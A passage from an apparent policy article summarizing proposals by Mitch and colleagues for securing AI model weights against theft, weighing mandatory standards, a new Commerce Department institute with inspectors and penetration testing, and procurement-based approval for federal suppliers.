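Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which approach produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well regulated companies protect themselves. They recommend choosing an approach based on how much harm a stolen model could cause. A catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the developer, so a developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. This supports mandatory standards for the most dangerous models. For a replaceable commercial model, certification or government help may be enough.

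Mandatory standards would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspectors who can judge a developer's defences. Mitch and colleagues also propose that government teams try to break into developers' systems, which would give the regulator better evidence than a completed checklist. Congress has struggled to renew an information-sharing law that most of its members support, so creating the institute could take years. Security approval for federal suppliers could start sooner because it needs only guidance from the White House budget office and changes to purchasing rules, but it wouldn't cover developers that choose not to sell to the government.
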